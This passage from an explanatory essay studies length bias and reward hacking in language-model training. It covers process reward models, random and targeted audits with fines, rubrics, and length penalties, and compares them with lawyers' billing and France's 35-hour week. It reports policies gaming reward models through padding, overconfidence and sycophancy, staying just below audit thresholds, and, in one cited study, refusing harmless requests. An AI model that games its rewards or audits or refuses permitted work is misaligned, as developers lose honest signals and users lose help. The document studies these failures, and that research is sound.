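Models that reason longer tend to do better. *MMR-Life* (2026) tested models on questions about sets of everyday photographs. Across 14 models, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of average response length, so each doubling in length went with about the same gain in accuracy. But models that write more may also be better in other ways. When the researchers gave the same model a larger reasoning budget, it did better at analogies but not at inductive reasoning.

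When a model answers the same problem many times, its longer answers tend to be less accurate. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and found this pattern on both easy and hard problems. The researchers suggest that a bad start is the cause. They cut answers off partway and had the model finish them. The longer the partial answer, the further accuracy could fall below that of a fresh attempt.

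The relationship between length and accuracy varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to competition problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93% right in its best groups, which were shorter than average, and 44% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84% right in its longest group, only a few points below its best. Harder problems also draw longer answers, which may explain some of DeepSeek-R1's drop. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing answers of different lengths to the same question. When a model solved a question only some of the time, its accuracy peaked near the usual length of its correct answers. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always or almost never solved.

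#### Same plan, more words

None of these comparisons separates the number of tokens from their content. Wang and Reid (2026) came closer in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* They paired answers that the same model had written to the same question, where one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other and a language model judged that both followed the same plan. The models had written both answers in the ordinary way.

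When two answers to a competition mathematics problem followed the same plan, the longer one was right 0.5 percentage points less often in 13 reasoning models and 0.4 points more often in five models not trained to reason. The longer answer did noticeably better only in a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where it was right 1.9 points more often. Results for both groups of reasoning models were similar when a second judge decided whether the plans matched. In one small Qwen model, length and accuracy correlated at −0.25 across all answers, but the correlation almost disappeared among answers with the same plan. The long answers had apparently been worse because the model wrote them when it was struggling.

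Wang and Reid then labelled what the extra tokens did, without knowing which answer in a pair was right. Restating or elaborating a step never predicted whether the longer answer did better or worse, but checking a result did in some model families, including the DeepSeek models. Extra reasoning therefore seems to help when it catches errors.

A checker that scores only the final answer rewards this kind of work indirectly, because the work makes correct answers more common. It neither rewards nor penalizes restating a step, so a policy can keep useless habits that don't lower its accuracy.

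### When the evaluator scores the steps

A checker tests whether an answer is right but doesn't show which of the response's several thousand tokens made it right. To give more detailed feedback, developers train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. These models are also learned, and they can favour effort much as ordinary reward models do.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested for length bias by lengthening steps in mathematical solutions without changing their logic, either by repeating text or by having a language model rewrite it more wordily. The process reward model consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. Rewarding steps this way is a little like paying a windshield installer for looking busy, even though anyone can check the windshield afterwards.

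Their correction uses a second network, the bias estimator, which learns to predict the part of a score that comes from length and wordy style. Random noise in its input makes it harder for the estimator to use the actual reasoning. If $r$ is the original score of a step, $b$ the estimator's output and $\ell$ the step's length, the corrected score is

$$(r - c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\ell,$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the researchers choose. In the full version, both networks train together. The training penalises any correlation between $r$ and length and rewards a correlation between $b$ and length, while labels for correct and incorrect steps keep the combined score tied to the reasoning.

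To compare versions, Zheng and colleagues had each process reward model choose the best of 16 solutions. A solution's score was the score of its weakest step, so adding steps couldn't raise it, but making that step wordier could. The table shows the results for solutions written by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Scoring method | Accuracy, competition problems | Length in tokens | Accuracy, school problems | Length in tokens |
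|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original process reward model | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Charge for length only | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Full correction | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

The full correction chose much shorter solutions that were also right more often. The length penalty alone made the chosen solutions slightly shorter and hardly changed accuracy. For the two weaker models that also wrote solutions, the full correction mainly saved tokens, cutting length by about a quarter to a third. It raised their accuracy on the competition problems by 0.2 and 1.0 points, or one and five problems out of 500.

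Length-correction methods designed for whole answers did not work well for scoring steps. The local regression that subtracts the score expected from length lowered accuracy on the competition problems from 44.8% to 39.0%. A developer who moves from scoring answers to scoring steps may therefore need a different length correction.

### Occasional audits by a better judge

A program cannot check the answers to most requests, such as a request to explain opportunity cost. For these, a developer may have a better judge than the reward model, such as an expert or a larger model. Using that judge on every answer would be too expensive, but the developer can use it on a sample.

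Wang and colleagues tried this in their testbed, with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. In each of 600 training steps, the policy wrote 512 answers. The small reward model scored most of them. With probability $p$, an answer instead received the better "gold" score $z_g$, minus a fine if its rent $\rho$, the excess of the small model's score over the gold score, was too high:

$$R = z_g - F\,\max(0,\ \rho - \tau).$$

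The tolerance $\tau$ was the level of rent that 10% of answers exceeded before training. The researchers varied the audit probability $p$ and adjusted the fine rate $F$ to keep $pF$ at 1. They were testing an idea from Gary Becker's economic model of crime, in which a rare large fine deters as well as a frequent small one if the expected fine is the same.

Averaged over audited and unaudited cases, an answer earns

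$$z_g + (1-p)\,\rho - \max(0,\ \rho - \tau).$$

Below the tolerance, a policy keeps 98% of any extra rent if $p$ is 0.02 and 80% if $p$ is 0.2. Above the tolerance, it loses 0.02 or 0.2 points, respectively, for each extra unit of rent. More frequent audits are therefore somewhat stricter even on average, because they replace more of the small model's scores.

Two language models from an unrelated family then compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. In the table, rent's share is the part of the gain in the small model's score that the gold score did not match. It is negative when the gold score rose more than the small model's score.

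| Training run | Share audited | Win rate over the starting model | Rent's share of the gain | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 41% | 424 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 68.0% | 37% | 423 |
| Rare audits, fine rate 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 20% | 479 |
| Audits with fine rate 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 21% | 416 |
| Frequent audits, fine rate 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 11% | 504 |
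| Targeted audits, fine rate 20 | 8% | 73.1% | 5% | 470 |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −26% | 525 |
| Length penalty | 0% | 60.4% | 60% | 152 |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 0% | 61.4% | 22% | 728 |

At the same expected fine, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% interval: 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the rise came between audit frequencies of 2% and 5%, so the figure describes the trend across the three settings tested and may not predict results at others. Rare, severe audits halved rent's share of the gain but barely improved the answers.

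Large fines make training noisy. At an audit rate of 2%, only about ten of the 512 answers in a step faced an audit, and the fine on one of them could outweigh almost everything else in the update. The lowest relative score in training was −28.7 with rare audits, −7.5 with frequent ones and −1.3 with none. A person can become more careful just from hearing about a huge fine, but the policy changes only in response to the rewards it receives.

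Wang and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the fines, because auditing 5% of answers without fines added only 1.4 points. They didn't test audits without fines at 20%, where four times as many answers would have received the better score, so the better score's contribution at that rate is unknown.

#### Audits that a policy can anticipate

The targeted audits checked answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama reward model did. They led to the highest win rate except for using the gold score throughout. But they also checked 8% of answers instead of the planned 5%, because the two models' scores differed more as the policy changed. Per audit, targeted and random checks helped about equally.

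A policy can also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, much as some taxpayers report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. The researchers found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

#### Length and quality in the same runs

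The run that used the gold score for every answer had the highest win rate, and its answers were longer than those from training without audits. The gold score, a better measure of output, presumably rewarded length where it was useful, which a length penalty can't do.

The length penalty gave the lowest win rate. Wang and colleagues had chosen its strength in a 150-step pilot, where answers stayed close to their original length. Over 600 steps, the answers shrank to 152 tokens. The low win rate is therefore evidence against a penalty this strong, and a milder one might have done better.

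Taking the lower of two reward models' scores is meant to stop a policy from exploiting the errors of either one. Answers grew to 728 tokens, and their win rate with the judges fell below that of training without audits, even though their gold score was higher. There were only two such runs, and they differed a good deal, but the disagreement is a reminder that the gold score, which serves as the "true" quality in this testbed, is itself the output of two reward models.

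#### More comparisons for the reward model

A developer can also improve its existing reward model by training it on more comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons and used each one to choose the best of 64 answers from an untrained policy. As the number of comparisons grew, rent's share of the gain fell from 42% to 25% and then to 17%.

These figures come from selecting among answers without training the policy, so they may not apply to habits the policy learns in training. With the Qwen reward model, for example, formatting earned excess reward only after the policy had trained on that model's scores. The comparison labels also followed the gold score, so training on more comparisons brought the small reward models closer to that score. Training on more human comparisons would likewise bring a reward model closer to the raters' judgments,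 including their biases.

The audit results also come from very small models, and the better judge could be used freely. Auditing 5% of answers over a whole run took about 15,000 checks. Hiring experts to do that many would be expensive, and using a stronger language model would introduce that model's biases.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric, a list of requirements with points for each, is a compromise between a checker and an overall judgment. For the question about the deposit, a rubric could give three points for stating the rule, three for naming the exception that applies, two for the next step and two for making no false claims. A judge then answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one:

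$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,g_k(x,y),$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets requirement $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the number of points.

A rubric can include qualities that readers overlook, such as the safety requirements for clinical answers in *Preferred, Not Safer*. Because these were written in advance, a long and reassuring answer couldn't make up for missing them.

But a rubric of this kind can also reward length, because every requirement that an answer mention something gives the policy an incentive to mention more. Suppose the law has six exceptions, and the policy can't determine which one applies to the tenant. Naming one at random earns half a point on average, while naming all six earns three points and leaves the tenant to work out which one matters. The rubric's author can deduct points for irrelevant exceptions, but only after thinking of the problem.

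The law firm in *Incentives for Lawyers* made a similar change in 2007. It had been paying team leaders 30% to 50% of the client revenue from the hours they billed. It cut this share to 15%, raised salaries and added a bonus with five weighted parts. Commercial performance and financial performance counted for 25% each, developing junior lawyers for 20%, and the firm's public image and participation in management for 15% each. The scores combined objective measures with evaluators' judgment.

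Leaders then spent seven more hours a month on work they couldn't bill to clients, an increase of a third, and billed about 7.6 fewer hours. Their total hours hardly changed, so the new pay shifted their effort from billable to non-billable work. Each associate billed about nine more hours a month, and the firm made more profit on associates who had worked there under both systems.

The firm changed everyone's pay at the same time, so there was no comparison group, although the researchers controlled for the recession that followed. They also had no direct measure of leadership, so they used leaders' unbilled hours, which rise just as much when a partner sits through a pointless meeting as when the partner trains an associate well.

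## Capping or taxing length

An evaluator has to know something about quality to discount hours or judge output, but not to limit hours. A government can forbid long hours or make them expensive without finding out who is good at the job, and a developer can cap or penalize the number of tokens in a response without judging how good the response is.

### A cap on hours

In the two-type example, committed associates worked 3.45 hours so that the others wouldn't imitate them. Suppose a law forbids anyone to work more than 2 hours, the efficient amount for the committed type. The others can match that, and the bonus makes doing so worthwhile unless committed associates are very rare. Partners can no longer tell the types apart, so they pay everyone the average bonus, which is $3p$ if a share $p$ of associates is committed.

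The cap saves each committed associate the 0.53 previously lost to overwork. But each of the others now works 2 hours instead of 1, which wastes 0.5. Associates as a group gain if $0.53p > 0.5(1-p)$, which holds when $p$ exceeds about 0.49. Committed associates end up with $1 + 3p$ instead of 3.47, so they gain only if $p$ exceeds about 0.82. Between these two values, the cap benefits associates as a group but leaves the committed ones worse off, because they now share their bonus with the others.

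A different limit can do better. The table assumes 60% of associates are committed. In the last row, the government charges 1 for each hour beyond 2 and splits the revenue equally among all associates.

| Rule | Hours, committed and others | Committed end up with | Others end up with | Average | Can partners tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.45 and 1 | 3.47 | 0.50 | 2.28 | Yes |
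| Cap at 2 hours | 2 and 2 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 2.40 | No |
| Cap at 1 hour | 1 and 1 | 2.55 | 2.30 | 2.45 | No |
| Charge of 1 per hour beyond 2 | 3 and 1 | 3.35 | 1.10 | 2.45 | Yes |

The charge makes imitation more expensive, so 3 hours are now enough to deter the others. Unlike making the signal harder for everyone, it reduces the waste, because it replaces some of the burden of long hours with a payment that somebody else receives.

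The lower cap and the charge give the same average, since committed associates work one hour too few under the cap and one hour too many under the charge. But the cap stops overwork by removing the information that hours give about who is committed. In this example, that information affects only who receives the bonus. If every uncommitted partner also cost the firm 0.5, a cap at 2 hours would raise the total only when more than about 66% of associates were committed.

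### France's 35-hour week

One of the best-studied limits on working hours is a French law, announced in 1998, that cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35 without a loss of pay. It took effect in 2000 for firms with at least 20 workers and in 2002 for smaller ones. The law was less strict than a cap, because employers could still ask for longer hours if they paid a 25% premium.

*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) compares firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18. Until 2002, only the larger firms had to adopt the shorter workweek. Relative to the smaller firms, the larger firms' total hours fell by about 6%, while their value added (roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) fell by only 1%.

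The number of jobs didn't change, but the reform came with payroll tax cuts. The researchers estimate that without these cuts, jobs would have fallen by 4%, total hours by 9.5% and value added by 1.6%. After accounting for changes in the mix of skills and for diminishing returns, they estimate that productivity rose by about 2%.

So output fell much less than hours did. The rat-race example doesn't predict this, because its extra hours are as productive as any others and are wasteful only because they are so burdensome. Employees may have worked harder in the time they had, or the last hours of a long week may produce little. Carry and colleagues have no direct measure of how hard people worked or how much work went unrecorded. But employees reported shorter hours in a national survey, so at least some of the reduction was real.

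The reform is also a weak test of the rat race. The employees most likely to compete by working late are managers and professionals, who held about a tenth of the jobs, and the reform mostly gave them extra holidays instead of a shorter week.

*The 35-hour workweek in France* (Estevão and Sá, 2008) compared employees of large and small firms before and after the workweek was shortened. It found no effect on total employment but more turnover, as firms let go of workers who had become more expensive. Some of the hours moved to work that the law didn't reach, as more people took second jobs and some employees of large firms went to small ones.

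### Three ways to limit tokens

A developer can limit length in several ways. In the table, $r$ is the original reward, $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens, $L$ is a length limit and $k$ is the penalty per token. For answers that a program can check, $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

| Limit | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hard limit | $r$ if $\ell \le L$, and a very low reward otherwise |
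| Charge per token | $r - k\ell$ |
| Charge on correct answers only | $z\,(1 - k\ell)$ |

#### A hard limit

The earlier policy's answers averaged 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50, before a small reward for length raised the average to 300. Under a hard limit of 250 tokens, the best policy has the distribution that averaged 300, cut off at 250 and rescaled, which gives an average of 224. Without the reward for length, the average under the same limit would be 186. The policy therefore still pads the answers that the limit allows, and many end up just below it.

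#### A charge on every token

A charge per token lowers the incentive itself. If the reward model pays $b$ points per token, the average length after training becomes

$$m + \frac{(b-k)\,s^2}{t},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation before training. In the example $b$ is 0.002, so a charge of 0.002 keeps the average at 200 tokens and a charge of 0.004 cuts it to 100. If an extra token is really worth 0.0005 points, the right charge is 0.0015, which gives 225 tokens. The developer should charge only for the overpayment, and to do that it has to know how large the overpayment is.

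In a firm, taxing hours raises their cost to the associate, while giving them less weight changes what partners conclude from them. In training, both remedies subtract a multiple of length from the score. A penalty per token is therefore equivalent to giving length less weight, and the right size is just as hard to find. Singhal and colleagues' penalty worked on only one of three datasets, and the one in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* gave the lowest win rate of any method tested.

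#### A charge on correct answers only

With a checker, a developer can restrict the length penalty to correct answers. This matters most for hard problems. The table gives the length that maximizes reward when the penalty is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens. It uses the earlier accuracy curve, $A(1 - e^{-\ell/1000})$, but the highest accuracy $A$ now varies with the problem.

| | Easier problem, $A = 0.9$ | Hard problem, $A = 0.1$ |
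|---|---|---|
| Charge on every answer | 3,800 tokens, 88% right | 1,600 tokens, 8.0% right |
| Charge on correct answers only | 3,850 tokens, 88% right | 3,850 tokens, 9.8% right |

On the easier problem, it makes almost no difference whether the developer penalizes length in every answer or only in correct ones. On the hard one, penalizing every answer favours giving up early, and if $A$ is below 0.02, the best response is not to reason at all. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, $A$ multiplies the whole expected reward, so the best length is the same however hard the problem is.

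GRPO widens the difference between penalising length in every answer and penalising it only in correct ones. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, a per-token penalty on every answer means their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides by the small spread in rewards, so even a tiny penalty strongly favours the shortest wrong answer. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, all the wrong answers get a reward of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

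Users and developers may disagree about whether the policy should keep trying. A user who would give up two percentage points of accuracy to save 1,000 tokens would want it to stop at 1,600 tokens on the hard problem. A developer might want it to continue during training, because a policy can learn only from problems it sometimes solves.

#### Teaching brevity beforehand

A developer can also make answers shorter before any reward training, which lowers $m$ in the formula without changing $b$. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports on models that answer questions about images, which the company trained on data selected to be concise and correct. Its 4-billion-parameter model used about 30 tokens per answer, compared with 1,284 for a Qwen model of the same size, and was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 70.4% for Qwen.

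It was also 14 percentage points more accurate than the same model trained on the unselected data. The selection improved the data in ways other than brevity, so the gain doesn't measure what brevity alone contributes. DatologyAI sells data selection, so it has an interest in the result. If a developer later trained such a model on a reward that overvalues length, its answers could start growing again, though from a shorter starting length.

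### When a limit on length changes something else

These limits all act on length, but a reward model also raises its score for other features. Economists study such cases with the multitask model that Holmström and Milgrom published in 1991. In it, an agent divides effort among several tasks, the principal can reward some tasks more easily than others, and effort on one task can make another harder or easier.

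Suppose a score pays $a$ per unit of length $l$ and $d$ per unit of confidence $c$, both measured from where the policy started. The policy gains

$$a\,l + d\,c - \left(\frac{l^2 + c^2}{2} + \frac{l\,c}{2}\right).$$

The part in brackets is the cost. Its last term makes the two features compete, since more of one raises the cost of adding the other. The gain is largest when

$$l = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(a - \tfrac{d}{2}\right), \qquad c = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(d - \tfrac{a}{2}\right).$$

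With $a = d = 1$, length and confidence are both 0.67. If the developer halves $a$ to discourage length, length falls to 0 and confidence rises to 1, even though $d$, the reward for confidence, hasn't changed. To bring length to 0 and keep confidence at 0.67, the developer would have to cut $a$ to 0.33 and $d$ to 0.67.

The cost in this example equals the KL penalty, with $t = 1$, for shifting the average length and confidence of a policy's answers when the two are jointly normal with a correlation of −0.5. The features compete because the starting policy's shorter answers tend to sound more confident, which is plausible because caveats take up space. If longer answers tended to sound more confident instead, lowering the reward for length would reduce both length and confidence.

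### A length charge that lowered accuracy

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this on a real policy in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run. Every run also capped answers at 256 tokens during training.

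They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. For each TriviaQA question, the policy also gave a probability that its answer was correct.

| | Before training | No charge | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
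| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without the length penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. The penalty reduced length as intended, but optimisation pressure moved to confidence, another feature that the reward model favours. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty gives the policy a further reason to drop the hedges.

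The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy under the highest length penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The researchers also didn't check whether the reward model scored the trained policies' answers higher when they were more confident, so the explanation is less certain than the measurements.

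The reward model had little length bias to correct. Without a length penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, although the hard limit may have held them back. The smaller penalty brought them close to their original length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. Only the larger penalty did clear harm, and it made answers shorter than they were before training. This resembles lowering $a$ below zero in the multitask example. A milder penalty may be safe, though four runs per setting are too few to rule out moderate harm.

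#### Where the pressure goes

A penalty on length could favour flattery as well as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people who asked whether they had behaved badly, in cases where Reddit users had judged that they had. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. In the training runs, however, the policies didn't become significantly more likely to change an answer when a user objected.

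They also cite Miao and colleagues, who applied a length penalty to three other models. The answers still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive caution, with policies refusing harmless requests. Since one length penalty was accompanied by overconfidence and another by refusals, a developer can't assume that the next policy will shift toward either one.

### Why tests on fixed answers can miss this

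Developers usually test a repaired reward model by checking, on a fixed set of answers, that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can't show whether the repair removed the bias or only moved it elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof uses a small example in which answers have three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of each, but only quality has real value. The repair removes the points for length. In the test set the three features are uncorrelated, so the repair looks perfect.

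What happens in training depends on how the features go together in the starting policy's own answers. If each feature has a variance of 1, removing the payment for length changes the average of any other feature by

$$-\frac{\text{its correlation with length}}{t}.$$

The table lists four starting policies with $t = 1$. It reverses the sign of one correlation in the original proof, where confidence falls instead of rising, because the researchers count any shift in an irrelevant feature as redirection.

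| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the repair and the test set are identical in all four rows, so every test on that set gives the same result for each row. Adding questions or features to the test doesn't help if the answers don't come from the policy.

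The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Fixed tests are still somewhat informative. In a study that the researchers cite, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models and found that accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated at 0.61 with the performance of policies trained on them. If the test set consists of the starting policy's own answers, a developer can also reweight them by $\exp(r/t)$ to estimate the effect of training. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes, and reward models tend to go wrong in those cases.

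#### Evidence that can tell them apart

To tell the four results apart, a developer has to optimise against the reward model with and without the repair, then measure how the answers differ in true quality and in each irrelevant feature that the repair didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough, which follows almost directly from how they define the four results. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two different starting policies.

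If a length cap or tax lowers quality, the developer can try weaker versions. If one of them raises quality, the original was too strong, but if none does, the cap or tax is removing something that made answers better. The developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality, and a result showing no harm applies only to the features measured.

The researchers applied part of this procedure to the local regression, which estimates the score expected for an answer's length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, this repair cut the average size of the correlation between score and length on general requests from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four recent reward models all had negative correlations after the repair, and in three of them the correlation was farther from zero than before. When the models chose the best of several answers,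 the repair improved some choices and worsened others. On school mathematics, one model chose correctly 3.6 percentage points less often.

They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing reward-model biases. None of the studies reported enough to establish a successful repair. For five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve, including the rewritten comparisons of Kim and colleagues, improved the answers, but their studies didn't track enough other features to rule out a new bias. For the other thirteen, even the effect on quality is unclear. None of the 30 studies measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers. Some of the methods may still be successful repairs that nobody has tested in this way.

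### Whether effort has a fixed budget

Wang and Huang use a version of the multitask model to argue that reward hacking is inevitable. Their agent divides its fixed budget of effort $E$, with $e_i$ going to quality $i$, as if it maximised

$$\sum_i \tilde w_i\,g_i(e_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i e_i \le E,$$

where $g_i$ turns effort into quality with diminishing returns. The weight $\tilde w_i$ is $\alpha r_i + (1-\alpha)w_i$ for a quality that the evaluation covers and $(1-\alpha)w_i$ for one that it doesn't. Here $w_i$ is what the quality is worth to the principal, $r_i$ is what the evaluation pays for it, and $\alpha$ is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour.

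Suppose the evaluation gives a weight of 2 to visible detail and 0 to checking facts, the principal values each at 1, and $\alpha$ is one half. The agent's weights are then 1.5 and 0.5. If $g_i(e) = 2\sqrt{e}$ and there are 10 units of effort, the agent spends 9 on detail and 1 on checking, although the principal would want 5 on each. The neglect of checking would disappear if there were no evaluation gap or if $\alpha = 0$.

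Using a single overall score does not make misallocated effort inevitable. If the score equalled the principal's own weighted sum of all the qualities, an agent maximising it would divide its effort correctly. Wang and Huang argue that a single score can control only one direction of quality and must leave the rest uncontrolled, but their proof requires the evaluation to leave some qualities out entirely, as evaluations often do in practice.

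The paper extends the argument to agents that use tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to evaluate, ten tools produce 55 qualities (10 tools and 45 pairs) and twenty produce 210 (20 tools and 190 pairs). A developer who can run five tests per tool would cover 91% of the qualities in the smaller system and 48% in the larger one. This count treats every quality as equally important. The paper contains no experiments, but it predicts that giving the same model more tools will worsen the qualities nobody evaluates, which can be tested.

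The model's fixed budget doesn't describe padding well, because it assumes that more visible detail must come at the expense of something else. The 200-word answer about the deposit contained everything in the 100-word one, so its extra words replaced nothing. Padding increases the total, which Holmström and Milgrom's approach can allow for because total effort can vary with what the principal pays. A fixed budget better describes neglect, as when training does little to improve fact-checking because all the reward comes from other things.

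The two versions also differ in what happens when a developer rewards length less. Under a fixed budget, the freed effort goes to every other quality. If the evaluation in the example gave a reward of 1 for visible detail instead of 2, effort on checking would double from 1 unit to 2. In the Llama experiment, accuracy fell when the penalty on length increased. Wang and Huang allow that the same effort can serve several qualities, so if writing at length also helps a policy get facts right, penalizing length could lower accuracy even in their model.

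A hard limit on tokens would create something like a fixed budget. If answers can't exceed 256 tokens and the policy already uses all of them, adding a heading means cutting something else. A reward model that overvalues headings would therefore do more damage than it would without the limit.
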